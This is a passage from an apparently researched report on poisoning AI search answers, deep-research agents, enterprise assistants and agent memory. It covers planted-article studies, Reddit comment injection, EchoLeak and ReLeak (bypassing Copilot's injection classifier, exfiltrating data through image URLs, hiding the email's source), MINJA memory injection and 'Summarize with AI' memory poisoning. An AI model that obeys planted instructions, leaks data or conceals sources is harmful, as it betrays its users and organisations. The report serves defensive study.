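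The answers later changed. When Gizmodo put the question to Google, the AI Overview stated that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot dog eating. When ChatGPT was asked for real data, its response described the claim as misleading or humorous and linked to Germain's page and the follow-up coverage. The links suggest that the answers changed partly because a search could by then find better evidence, including a BBC article explaining that the contest was invented. News outlets would probably never publish such an article to correct a false claim about an obscure clinic.

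It is unclear whether the companies fixed more than this one answer. Germain had also invented police officers who hula-hoop while directing traffic. After the BBC story came out, a Scientific American host searched for them during the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and an AI Overview described two as real.

A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, and failed. Germain told Scientific American that his own page probably won because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated its claim, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If he is right, debunking a page can raise its search ranking. His test shows that a single page can be enough, but a few attempts are weak evidence of how often that happens.

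### Which sites the services cite, and who can post there

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured this route much more systematically. In March 2026, the Fudan University team put 120 questions to ten search services. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six mainly serve the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The questions asked for product advice, technical facts, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied 36% of the citations, so the pooled totals are weighted towards its citation patterns.

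The 20 domains each service cited most accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. These top-20 lists differ a good deal between services. The average overlap between two lists (shared domains divided by all domains on either list) was 0.20, equivalent to about seven shared domains. Some services also cite their owners' sites disproportionately. Wenxin belongs to Baidu, and 24% of its citations went to Baidu's domains, nearly 14 times the share those domains received from the other services. An attacker therefore has to choose a site with a particular service in mind.

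On average, 8.2 of each service's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. The cited pages on those domains are not necessarily written by ordinary users, since a link to YouTube, for example, may lead to a broadcaster's channel.

In April, Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to post on 22 such platforms by trying to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 19 platforms the barriers to opening an account were low or medium, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. The table gives some examples.

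| Platform | To open an account | Limits on posting | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | E-mail address | None found | Low |
| LinkedIn | E-mail address | None found | Low |
| Medium | E-mail address | 2 a day | Low |
| CSDN, a Chinese programming site | Phone and WeChat account | 2 a day | Low |
| Sohu, a Chinese news portal | Real-name identity check | 5 a day | Low |
| Reddit | E-mail address | Requires karma, points earned from other users | High |
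| Toutiao, a Chinese news app | Phone | Requires 1,000 followers and a record of readers | Not tested |
| Yahoo | E-mail address | Partner media only | Not tested |

These ratings describe the obstacles for a researcher who has no reason to conceal their identity. An identity check is also free for an attacker, but it leaves a record of their name that an investigator could find.

### What became of the planted articles

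For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, one on each of three subjects on each of nine platforms that the services often cite. Two subjects were invented, an engineering concept and a keyboard, and the third was the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained markers, which were made-up names and figures that no service had produced beforehand, so the team could trace a marker in an answer to the articles. They then questioned all ten services every day for a week.

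Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept within seven days, though a single citation of one article was enough for a service to count. Across all 1,004 answers on the three subjects, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

The study also gives much higher rates, which count only the answers from the day a service first cited the articles on that subject onward. These rates exclude services that never cited the articles, and an attacker cannot count on being cited. The last column below is a rough estimate of the rate over all answers, assuming the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three subjects.

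| Subject | Services that ever cited it | Cited, after first citation | Marker, after first citation | Cited, all answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | 9% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | 5% |

On the junior programmers question, only three answers in the whole week contained a marker after the first citation, about 1% of the answers on that subject. Existing coverage seems to protect a subject well against planted text. The invented keyboard had no coverage of its own, but a question about which keyboard to buy brings in pages about real ones. The subjects also differ in other ways, including the kind of question asked, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. A marker shows only that an answer used the article's text, and the study did not measure whether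 the answers persuaded anyone.

A second round tested ten more invented subjects, among them a snack shop, a toy and a television show, with one post each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. For nine of the ten, at least one answer cited a planted post or contained a marker. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a marker. These rates are higher than in the main experiment, as one would expect, because the team used the three platforms that had worked best and only subjects that nobody else had written about. The one failure was a scented storage box whose name the services apparently misread. DeepSeek cited none of the planted posts in either round.

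The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a platform that the services often cite and a matching one on a platform they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform produced the first citation or marker. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress blog still had no citations after a week with 40 posts.

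That last result is hard to reconcile with Germain's page, which was also on a personal website. But no other pages competed with his on its subject, while the blog posts described real places, and an established journalist's site may rank better than an unknown blog. Relying on their own website is probably an attacker's least dependable option.

More posts on a good platform led to more citations, with diminishing returns. One post on Sohu led to 24 citations across the ten services, and 20 posts led to 128, about five times as many. Each number of posts was tested with a different invented subject, so the comparison is only rough.

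Liu and colleagues also deleted all 27 articles on day 11, after that day's questions, and kept asking until day 15. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on days 12 to 15, and several other services did so at a low rate. Citations on the junior programmers question had stopped by day 12. The most likely explanation for the remaining citations is that some services keep copies of pages or refresh their indexes slowly. Four days of follow-up is too short to show how long such citations last, but while they do, a user who follows the link finds no page to check.

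### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

An attacker can plant text in a comment on a popular page that already appears in search results, which avoids having to get a new article ranked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this method in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. The attacker cannot predict the searches, but different searches on one topic often return the same pages, and some of those pages let anyone comment or edit.

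The study measures how often a page comes back by its recurrence:

ρ(u) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Q is a set of related questions and R(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q, so the recurrence ρ(u) is the share of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves page u. For example, a forum thread that an agent retrieves for 12 out of 16 questions about cancelling a contract has a recurrence of 0.75. One YouTube video reached the maximum of 1 because the agent OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

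Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 176 questions, in 11 groups, through three open agents, OmniThink, STORM and Co-STORM. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 groups had a page from these sites that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. Questions about cancelling a Comcast contract had between 8 and 48 of these recurring pages, depending on the agent, while questions about weight-loss supplements had at most one. The researchers chose topics on which people often seek advice from strangers, so these shares are probably higher than for questions in general.

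They then simulated the attack without posting anything, using software that sat between the agent and the search engine. When a search returned a targeted page, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to the search engine's extract of about 25 words. Otherwise it changed nothing. In a second version, the agent received complete Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end.

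| Agent | Planted text | Text reached the agent | Product named, if text reached it | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 13 words, one page | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 13 words, one page | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 13 words, one page | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Co-STORM | 130 words, three full threads | 36% | 53% | 19% |
| STORM | 130 words, three full threads | 76% | 41% | 31% |
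| OmniThink | 130 words, three full threads | 62% | 30% | 18% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that named the product in runs where the text reached the agent. Across all runs with one altered page, 22% to 37% of reports named the product.

Because the searches were real, the test fairly measures whether a search returns the page. It assumes that the site publishes the comment, moderators leave it alone and the search engine recrawls the page. The 13-word version also assumes that the search engine picks the attacker's sentence for its extract from a thread that may run to thousands of words, which seems the most generous assumption. The full-thread version does not need this assumption, and the product still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports, although the planted text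 was typically less than 4% of what the agent received. But that version altered three pages instead of one, so the two are not directly comparable.

A page that agents retrieve repeatedly in one set of runs may not appear in the next. In the 13-word test, OmniThink never retrieved the targeted page in the product-comparison group, although the same video had earlier come back for every question there. The subject also matters, since reports readily named an invented roadside-assistance service but seldom an invented cryptocurrency. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is old by 2026 standards. Newer models might do better or worse, since the tests on fixed collections found no steady improvement from one release to the next.

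Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could only count the citations of commercial agents, because testing an attack on them would have meant publishing false text. User-content sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. An attack through Reddit therefore seems more likely to succeed against Gemini, although OpenAI's agent may read pages that it does not cite.

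Reddit is the obvious target in the Cornell data, but the Fudan team found it one of the hardest places to post because of its karma requirement and strict deletion. Neither study measured how long a planted comment survives there. Some attackers evidently get past these barriers. After a draft of the Cornell paper circulated, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through it, and changed their moderation. The researchers then emulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and the report named a non-existent compound in 10%.

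False text can go unnoticed for much longer on other sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

### False evidence that appears to agree

An attacker who publishes in several places can also make the pages seem to confirm one another. Bi and colleagues mention a televised consumer investigation of March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

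*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of supporting evidence for a planted claim, using a closed test environment built from 72,039 real web pages. The researchers added 770 planted pages at a time, an average of five for each of 154 invented brands. They kept the claim about each brand the same but presented it at three levels. Pages at the first level simply asserted the claim, pages at the second placed it inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and pages at the third presented it with ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to back it up.

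Ten agents searched this environment to answer 120 shopping questions. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent recommended an invented brand after seeing it, for five of the ten models. Each cell shows the result for the normal prompt, then for a prompt that warned the agent about manipulated evidence. The bottom row is the plain average over all ten models.

| Model | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With apparent support |
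|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 / 17% | 39 / 20% | 52 / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 / 33% | 48 / 49% | 47 / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38 / 11% | 32 / 24% | 36 / 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36 / 19% | 38 / 31% | 44 / 38% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 / 36% | 59 / 43% | 69 / 60% |
| Average of ten models | 43 / 29% | 48 / 36% | 51 / 39% |

These rates exclude every run in which the agent never encountered the invented brand, so they estimate only the use probability, the last step in the chain. They are not comparable with the 7.5% of answers that contained a marker in the Fudan experiment, because those articles first had to be retrieved from the live web. The rates do show that 2026 models are still easy to mislead once they encounter planted text.

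Apparent support made the false claim more effective on average, though not for every model. The agents did not check less when the evidence looked better. With the warning, they found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs at every level of apparent support, yet their recommendations of invented brands rose from 29% to 39% as that support increased. Bi and colleagues suggest that checking changed the agent's mind less often when the false claim came with apparent support, but they could observe this directly in very few runs.

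### What the defences cost

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested a defence on Co-STORM that blocks eight large sites hosting user-written pages. This completely prevents attackers from using those sites to plant text. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured was very small. The average quality score, assigned by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, while the number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They distrust the score because it mainly reflects writing quality and may not register the loss of first-hand experience, so the real loss in quality could be larger. A block list also misses smaller forums and compromised websites.

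A second option is to have a language model check each retrieved text before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything. They also tested filters that need little compute and look for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such filters can catch the garbled strings that some older attacks produce. But the planted sentences in this study were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so the filters would have removed the genuine posts first.

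In their last test, they looked for signs of the attack in the finished report. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions about the same topic resembled each other. They conclude that comparing outputs does not reveal the attack. Reports on different questions would differ anyway, which weakens this evidence. Two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline.

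The warning prompt that Bi and colleagues tested is easier to adopt and reduced false recommendations for most models, though it had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. With the prompt, agents made an average of 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and processed about a quarter more text, which providers charge for. Answers also became slightly less useful for all ten models. Turning on explicit reasoning lowered the rate of false recommendations by 9 to 20 percentage points on the two models where the researchers could switch it on and off.

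### What placement costs, and where promotion ends

Companies already sell visibility in AI answers, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers. Advertised entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month for the English-language market, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for the Chinese one. These prices are poor estimates of what an attack would cost, because most of the money pays for monitoring answers and writing content. Only a minority of providers (six according to the study's table, three according to its text) offer to spread posts over several platforms, and none of the five English-market providers does.

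Liu and colleagues made one purchase, which is more informative about price. They made up an imaging technique, posed as researchers seeking attention for a new publication, and paid a vendor $14 for its cheapest Chinese-language option. Within 28 minutes of the payment, 13 posts were online on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated its made-up terms, which no service had produced before the purchase.

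That comes to about $1.08 per post. This was a single purchase from one vendor, on a subject with no competing pages, and it led to one confirmed citation by one service. It shows that $14 can be enough, but gives no success rate for estimating an attacker's expected cost. The same money would probably achieve much less on a subject with plenty of existing coverage.

The $14 paid for access to established accounts as well as for writing the posts. The accounts had previously promoted unrelated businesses. Four of the posts appeared on Toutiao, which requires users to have 1,000 followers before they can post articles. A newcomer would need time to build such an account, but the vendor already had some.

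Paying for this work does not in itself make it wrong. A company may describe its own product clearly and hope that AI services cite the page. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44% of the time it cited a company's own list ranking itself first. Such a list is biased but may be accurate. Gizmodo mentions another case Germain found, in which a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI service to describe its products as free from side effects, which is false and could hurt someone.

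Google's policy defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently, and now lists attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" as an example. According to PPC Land (2026), Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026, applying existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Google uses automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers to look for violations, and an offending site may rank lower in the results or not appear at all, as Gizmodo reports.

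The rule is hard to apply to text on other people's platforms. As Liu and colleagues point out, a cited page does not show who paid for it or why, although near-identical posts made within minutes of each other, by accounts that suddenly change subject, are good reason to investigate. The penalty also applies to websites, so Google can remove an attacker's own site from its results with little effect on anyone else, but it could hardly remove Reddit because of one planted comment. The policy covers only Google Search, so it does nothing about a false page that ChatGPT or Doubao cites.

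## Sending text into private documents and assistant memory from outside

Outsiders can't post directly to a company's private index, but many company assistants also search employees' mailboxes, calendars and shared files, and strangers send text to those every day. When the employee from the earlier example asks about parental leave, her assistant may search her inbox as well as the handbook. If a stranger has e-mailed her a paragraph saying that leave is now eight weeks, the retriever can return that paragraph too.

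### Channels that are already open

The table shows the usual arrangements, although each company configures them differently.

| Channel | What the sender needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail | An employee's address | The mail filter; a filter for hidden instructions, if the assistant has one |
| Calendar invitation | An employee's address | The setting that decides whether a stranger's invitation appears before anyone accepts it |
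| Support ticket | A public form, sometimes a customer account | The form's spam check; the staff who sort tickets |
| Supplier's file | A business relationship, or a supplier's stolen mailbox | A malware scan; the employee who decides where to save the file |
| Shared folder | An invitation, or a link that permits editing | The company's sharing rules; the folder's owner |

E-mail is the easiest route for the sender. Mail filters mainly look for spam, malicious software and known frauds, and a polite paragraph about leave is none of these. The description field of a calendar invitation can carry the same paragraph, but there is less evidence for this route because the Copilot cases described below began with e-mails and links.

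Support tickets may do more damage than e-mails. An e-mail normally affects only the answers its recipient gets, while a ticket enters a store that the whole support team's assistants may search. The company also can't close this channel, because it exists to accept text from strangers. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Ray Canzanese of the security firm Netskope says automated customer-service agents are especially vulnerable because they process so much outside material.

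If an attacker plants text in a supplier's file, an employee can bring it into the company's private documents by saving the file in a project folder. A malware scan will not flag a false sentence in a valid PDF. The employee might notice the sentence, but not if it is invisible on the page and readable only by the program that extracts the text. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's article for the security company Forcepoint, lists PDFs with hidden text, shared documents, support tickets, e-mail footers and chat messages among the ways into an assistant.

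### The dispute over write access

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov study public forums partly because they consider the usual laboratory assumption that an attacker has write access "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, consider the assumption realistic wherever users contribute to a knowledge base, a crawler collects material for it, or several customers share it.

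Neither paper tests its claim on a private store. Ramakrishnan and Balaji wrote 847 hostile test cases and gave them to models as retrieved text, which again sets the entry probability to 1. Flaws researchers have found in real products are better evidence, because the researchers had to get their text in from outside.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by e-mailing one of its employees. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can query it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case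 independently.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking e-mail, which could come from any address. Microsoft had a classifier to catch instructions aimed at the assistant. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

The e-mail then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made the retriever fetch it. Ravia says that guessing the employee's questions gave a relatively poor retrieval rate. The researchers did better with a long e-mail that covered many workplace subjects, because when a system splits such an e-mail into pieces, many different questions will each be close to one of them. Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked.

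Once Copilot had retrieved the e-mail, the generator received it together with the company's own material and followed the instructions in the e-mail. It put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the answer appeared on the employee's screen, an automatic request for the image carried those details to the attacker's server. Two more safeguards should have prevented this. One removed links to outside sites from answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

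The e-mail also contained an instruction not to cite it, so nothing in the answer showed where the problem came from. According to Reddy and Gujral, the most alarming thing the employee would have seen was a broken image.

Ravia and other accounts describe the attack as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to open the message or follow a link. However, as Reddy and Gujral note, the victim does have to use Copilot and ask a suitable question. The risk therefore depends on how often an employee uses the assistant. Someone who never uses it is safe from this attack, and each question an employee asks is another chance for the attack to succeed.

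Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and quotes Microsoft's advisory that the flaw let "an unauthorized attacker" disclose information. The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

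Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about this class of attack, describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right, because earlier attacks generally required the user to click something or point the assistant at a hostile page. Researchers took the data in a demonstration, and no attacker is known to have used the method.

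### Cases from 2026

Researchers reported several more flaws of this kind in 2026. The table lists the Copilot cases, with EchoLeak for comparison.

| Case | Made public | Way in | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | E-mail, no click | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | January 2026 | Link, one click | By publication |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Link in an e-mail, one click | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Malicious links and poisoned memory | By publication |
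| ReLeak | December 2026 | E-mail, no click | September to November 2026 |

The security firm Varonis found the three cases that used links. The link opens the assistant with a request already filled in, which the assistant treats as the user's own, so these attacks do not put a document in an index. Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). SearchLeak did affect them, and it could expose login codes sent by e-mail, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. According to an account on SoylentNews, a safeguard that neutralised the assistant's output took effect only after the browser had sent the data.

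ReLeak is more relevant to the access dispute because it shows that the route used by EchoLeak was still open. The same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, again e-mailed hidden instructions to an employee and got past Microsoft's classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways of getting the data out: through an image that Microsoft's Bing fetched, links in documents that Copilot created, and code that Copilot ran. The team told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so each flaw stayed open for between four and sixteen weeks after the report.

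Cato knew of no affected customers, but an attack that hides its own source would leave most victims with nothing to report. The safest reading is that these attacks worked on the real products when researchers tried them, and that nobody has published evidence of criminals using them.

The cases partly settle the dispute. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov group "proprietary" and "curated" stores together, but a mailbox is proprietary without being curated, because a company owns it and strangers add to it. An outsider can write to such a store by sending one e-mail. The objection still holds for a handbook folder that only three people can edit, since none of these attacks changed a document there.

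An outsider who can get an e-mail into an employee's mailbox still reaches fewer users than most poisoning experiments assume. In PoisonedRAG, the planted texts are in a collection that serves every user, whereas an e-mail to one employee is stored in that employee's mailbox. To reach more users, the attacker would have to e-mail everyone, which creates a pattern the mail filter could detect, or find an address that delivers to a shared mailbox.

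These flaws concern stolen data, but an attacker could use their first step, getting outside text into the system, to plant a false fact. A planted paragraph about eight weeks of leave can do harm without an image, link or program code. Blocking the routes that EchoLeak and ReLeak used to send data out therefore does little to prevent a false answer.

### Keeping outside content apart

The most direct defence is to quarantine material from outside, keeping it out of the main index until someone approves it or the user specifically asks for it. To answer a question about leave, the system would then search the handbook but not the inbox. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of hard separation and say that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. The drawback is that the system could miss relevant outside material, such as a supplier's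 email about a delivery date, unless it had been approved or the user specifically asked for it.

A milder version keeps outside text available but labels it, with a standing instruction that nothing inside the label counts as a command. This keeps the assistant more useful, but it relies on the generator following the instruction. A separate index avoids that reliance because the generator never receives the text.

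Willison's analysis suggests another defense, because theft of this kind requires private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, all in the same system. An operator could let the assistant read outside mail but block it from fetching internal files, or from producing links and images, while that mail is in its context. This helps against theft but not against false facts.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji measured how well several layers of defence work together. Without defences, 73.2% of their hostile cases succeeded, averaged over seven models. Filtering the retrieved text lowered this to 41.0%, adding clear boundaries between instructions and documents lowered it to 23.4%, and adding a check on the finished answer lowered it to 8.7%. The full set wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless material. They tested old models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. In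 ReLeak, AI agents wrote and tested the malicious prompts. Even a success rate of 8.7% may be enough for an attacker who can keep sending e-mails at almost no cost.

### Memory as a store that the assistant writes

An assistant selects what to save in its memory from what it reads, based on what is likely to be useful later, without an editor deciding what goes in. Microsoft (2026) describes three typical kinds of note: the user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions, such as always answering formally. An outsider who gets a sentence into that memory can influence conversations unrelated to the page or e-mail it came from.

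The chain of probabilities gains a step:

P(effect) = P(assistant reads the text) × P(saves it, given read) × P(recalls it, given saved) × P(uses it, given recalled)

The extra step makes each attempt less likely to work, but a note that is saved may be more likely to be retrieved later. Some assistants load saved preferences into every conversation, so the note does not have to resemble the user's question. Microsoft adds that an assistant treats a planted instruction as a legitimate preference of the user, which probably also makes the assistant more likely to follow it.

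Other agents save worked examples instead of short notes. After each task, the agent stores the question and the reasoning it used to answer it, then retrieves the most similar examples when a new question arrives. In the best-known experiments on poisoned memory, researchers attacked this design.

### MINJA and its critics

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions. Their attack, MINJA, needs a memory bank that all users share. In a hospital, for instance, the agent may use one doctor's solved queries to help answer another's.

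The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and fetches B's record, and the system saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, leaving out more of the claim each time. The agent keeps copying the reasoning from its saved examples. Eventually the saved question looks normal, but the saved reasoning still leads to B. A colleague who later asks about A may receive B's prescription.

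Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of victim and target in each of six set-ups. "Injected" is the share of the attacker's questions that produced the false reasoning, and "succeeded" is the share of later questions about the victim that the agent answered using that reasoning.

| Task | Model | Injected | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, swapped patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
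| Hospital records, swapped medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, swapped products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, swapped products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, shifted answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, shifted answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. For each pair, the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions, mixed in with 30 or 50 from other users. None of the other users' questions concerned the victim, so the memory held no true examples about patient A to compete with the false ones.

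In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that such conditions are idealised. They repeated the attack on a hospital agent, then ran it again after adding six legitimate records to the agent's memory, two of them about the victim.

| Memory before the attack | Examples retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
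| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved three examples, two true records about the patient were enough to make most attack attempts fail. With GPT-4o-mini, the false records mostly seem not to have been among the three retrieved. With Llama, they were still retrieved, but the model followed the correct examples. When the agent retrieved more examples, they included more of the false records.

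The criticism is sound, but the numbers probably overstate it, because the new test combined a memory that was harder to poison with a weaker attack. Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients and varied only the wording of the attack. Their attacker asked two questions (four in the last two rows), while Dong and colleagues' attacker asked 15. Their agent also compared questions by counting changed characters, while MINJA's targets used embeddings.

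Sunil and colleagues also argue that real hospitals, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That doesn't directly follow, because records about other subjects don't necessarily compete with the planted one. Dong and colleagues tested this by raising the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate on swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on shopping with GPT-4o it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. They suggest that questions about patients are short and so similar that even unrelated ones crowd out the false examples. A long history in the agent's memory protects a patient fairly well, so newly admitted patients may be more vulnerable.

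A MINJA attacker also needs access to the agent. Anyone could have this on a public chatbot with a shared memory, but in a hospital the attacker would have to be a staff member or someone using a stolen login. Giving each user a separate memory stops the basic form of the attack, but Dong and colleagues respond that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account.

### Getting a note saved without an account

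A complete outsider has to rely on something that the assistant reads for its user. There is still little evidence that this works reliably. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, which used malicious web pages, because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times before it took effect. A memory that discards duplicates would prevent that. Newer work targets assistants that people actually run. For example, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests covert injection against OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in ordinary files.

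Researchers have also found the weakness in commercial products. The Hacker News' report on Reprompt also describes ZombieAgent, a flaw unrelated to the attack above, in which hostile text reached ChatGPT through connected apps and could place lasting instructions in its memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch, the Copilot case from August, combined malicious links with poisoned memory.

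### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft's February 2026 report is the best evidence that people outside laboratories try this. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant something in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real companies promoting themselves, in 14 industries including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products.

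Most of these companies used a button labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicks it expects a summary of the page, but the link opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already typed in that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and traced it to free tools, including a website plugin, that their makers advertise as a way to build a presence in AI memory. Using them takes a company roughly as much effort as installing a plugin.

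The figure of 50 is a count of prompts, so it does not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. But Microsoft could count only the links in the traffic it examined, so the true number of companies is presumably higher.

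David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told IT Pro that security researchers are the main people demonstrating memory poisoning and that attackers do not yet use it widely. This fits Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, since marketing departments have evidently started using it already.

An attacker could also benefit from a note that a legitimate business planted in an assistant's memory. Microsoft points out that many of the sites promoted this way have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has stored a site as authoritative, it may also treat a stranger's comment there as authoritative.

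### Forcepoint's demonstration

Faizan's article for Forcepoint describes how a web page can plant a false memory in an assistant. An assistant with a browser visits a travel advice page where a paragraph hidden from human visitors names an invented company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The program that extracts the page's text keeps the hidden paragraph, and the assistant stores its claim as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the invented company.

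Faizan calls the accompanying program a simplified simulation, "not a full-fledged attack scenario", although Forcepoint advertises the research under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". It contains no language model. A few lines of code search the page for particular phrases, save whatever follows them and repeat it when asked about travel. The simulation makes the mechanism easy to understand, but it cannot show how often a real assistant would save the hidden sentence, which is the most uncertain step.

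In the same article, Faizan proposes a defence that stores each memory with its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it, and gives it a risk score before the assistant relies on it. Phrases such as "from now on" add 30 points, and so does a contact or web domain the organisation has never dealt with. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40. Changes to payment details, emergency contacts and similar subjects add 20 whatever their source. The system would reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it or ask the user about it.

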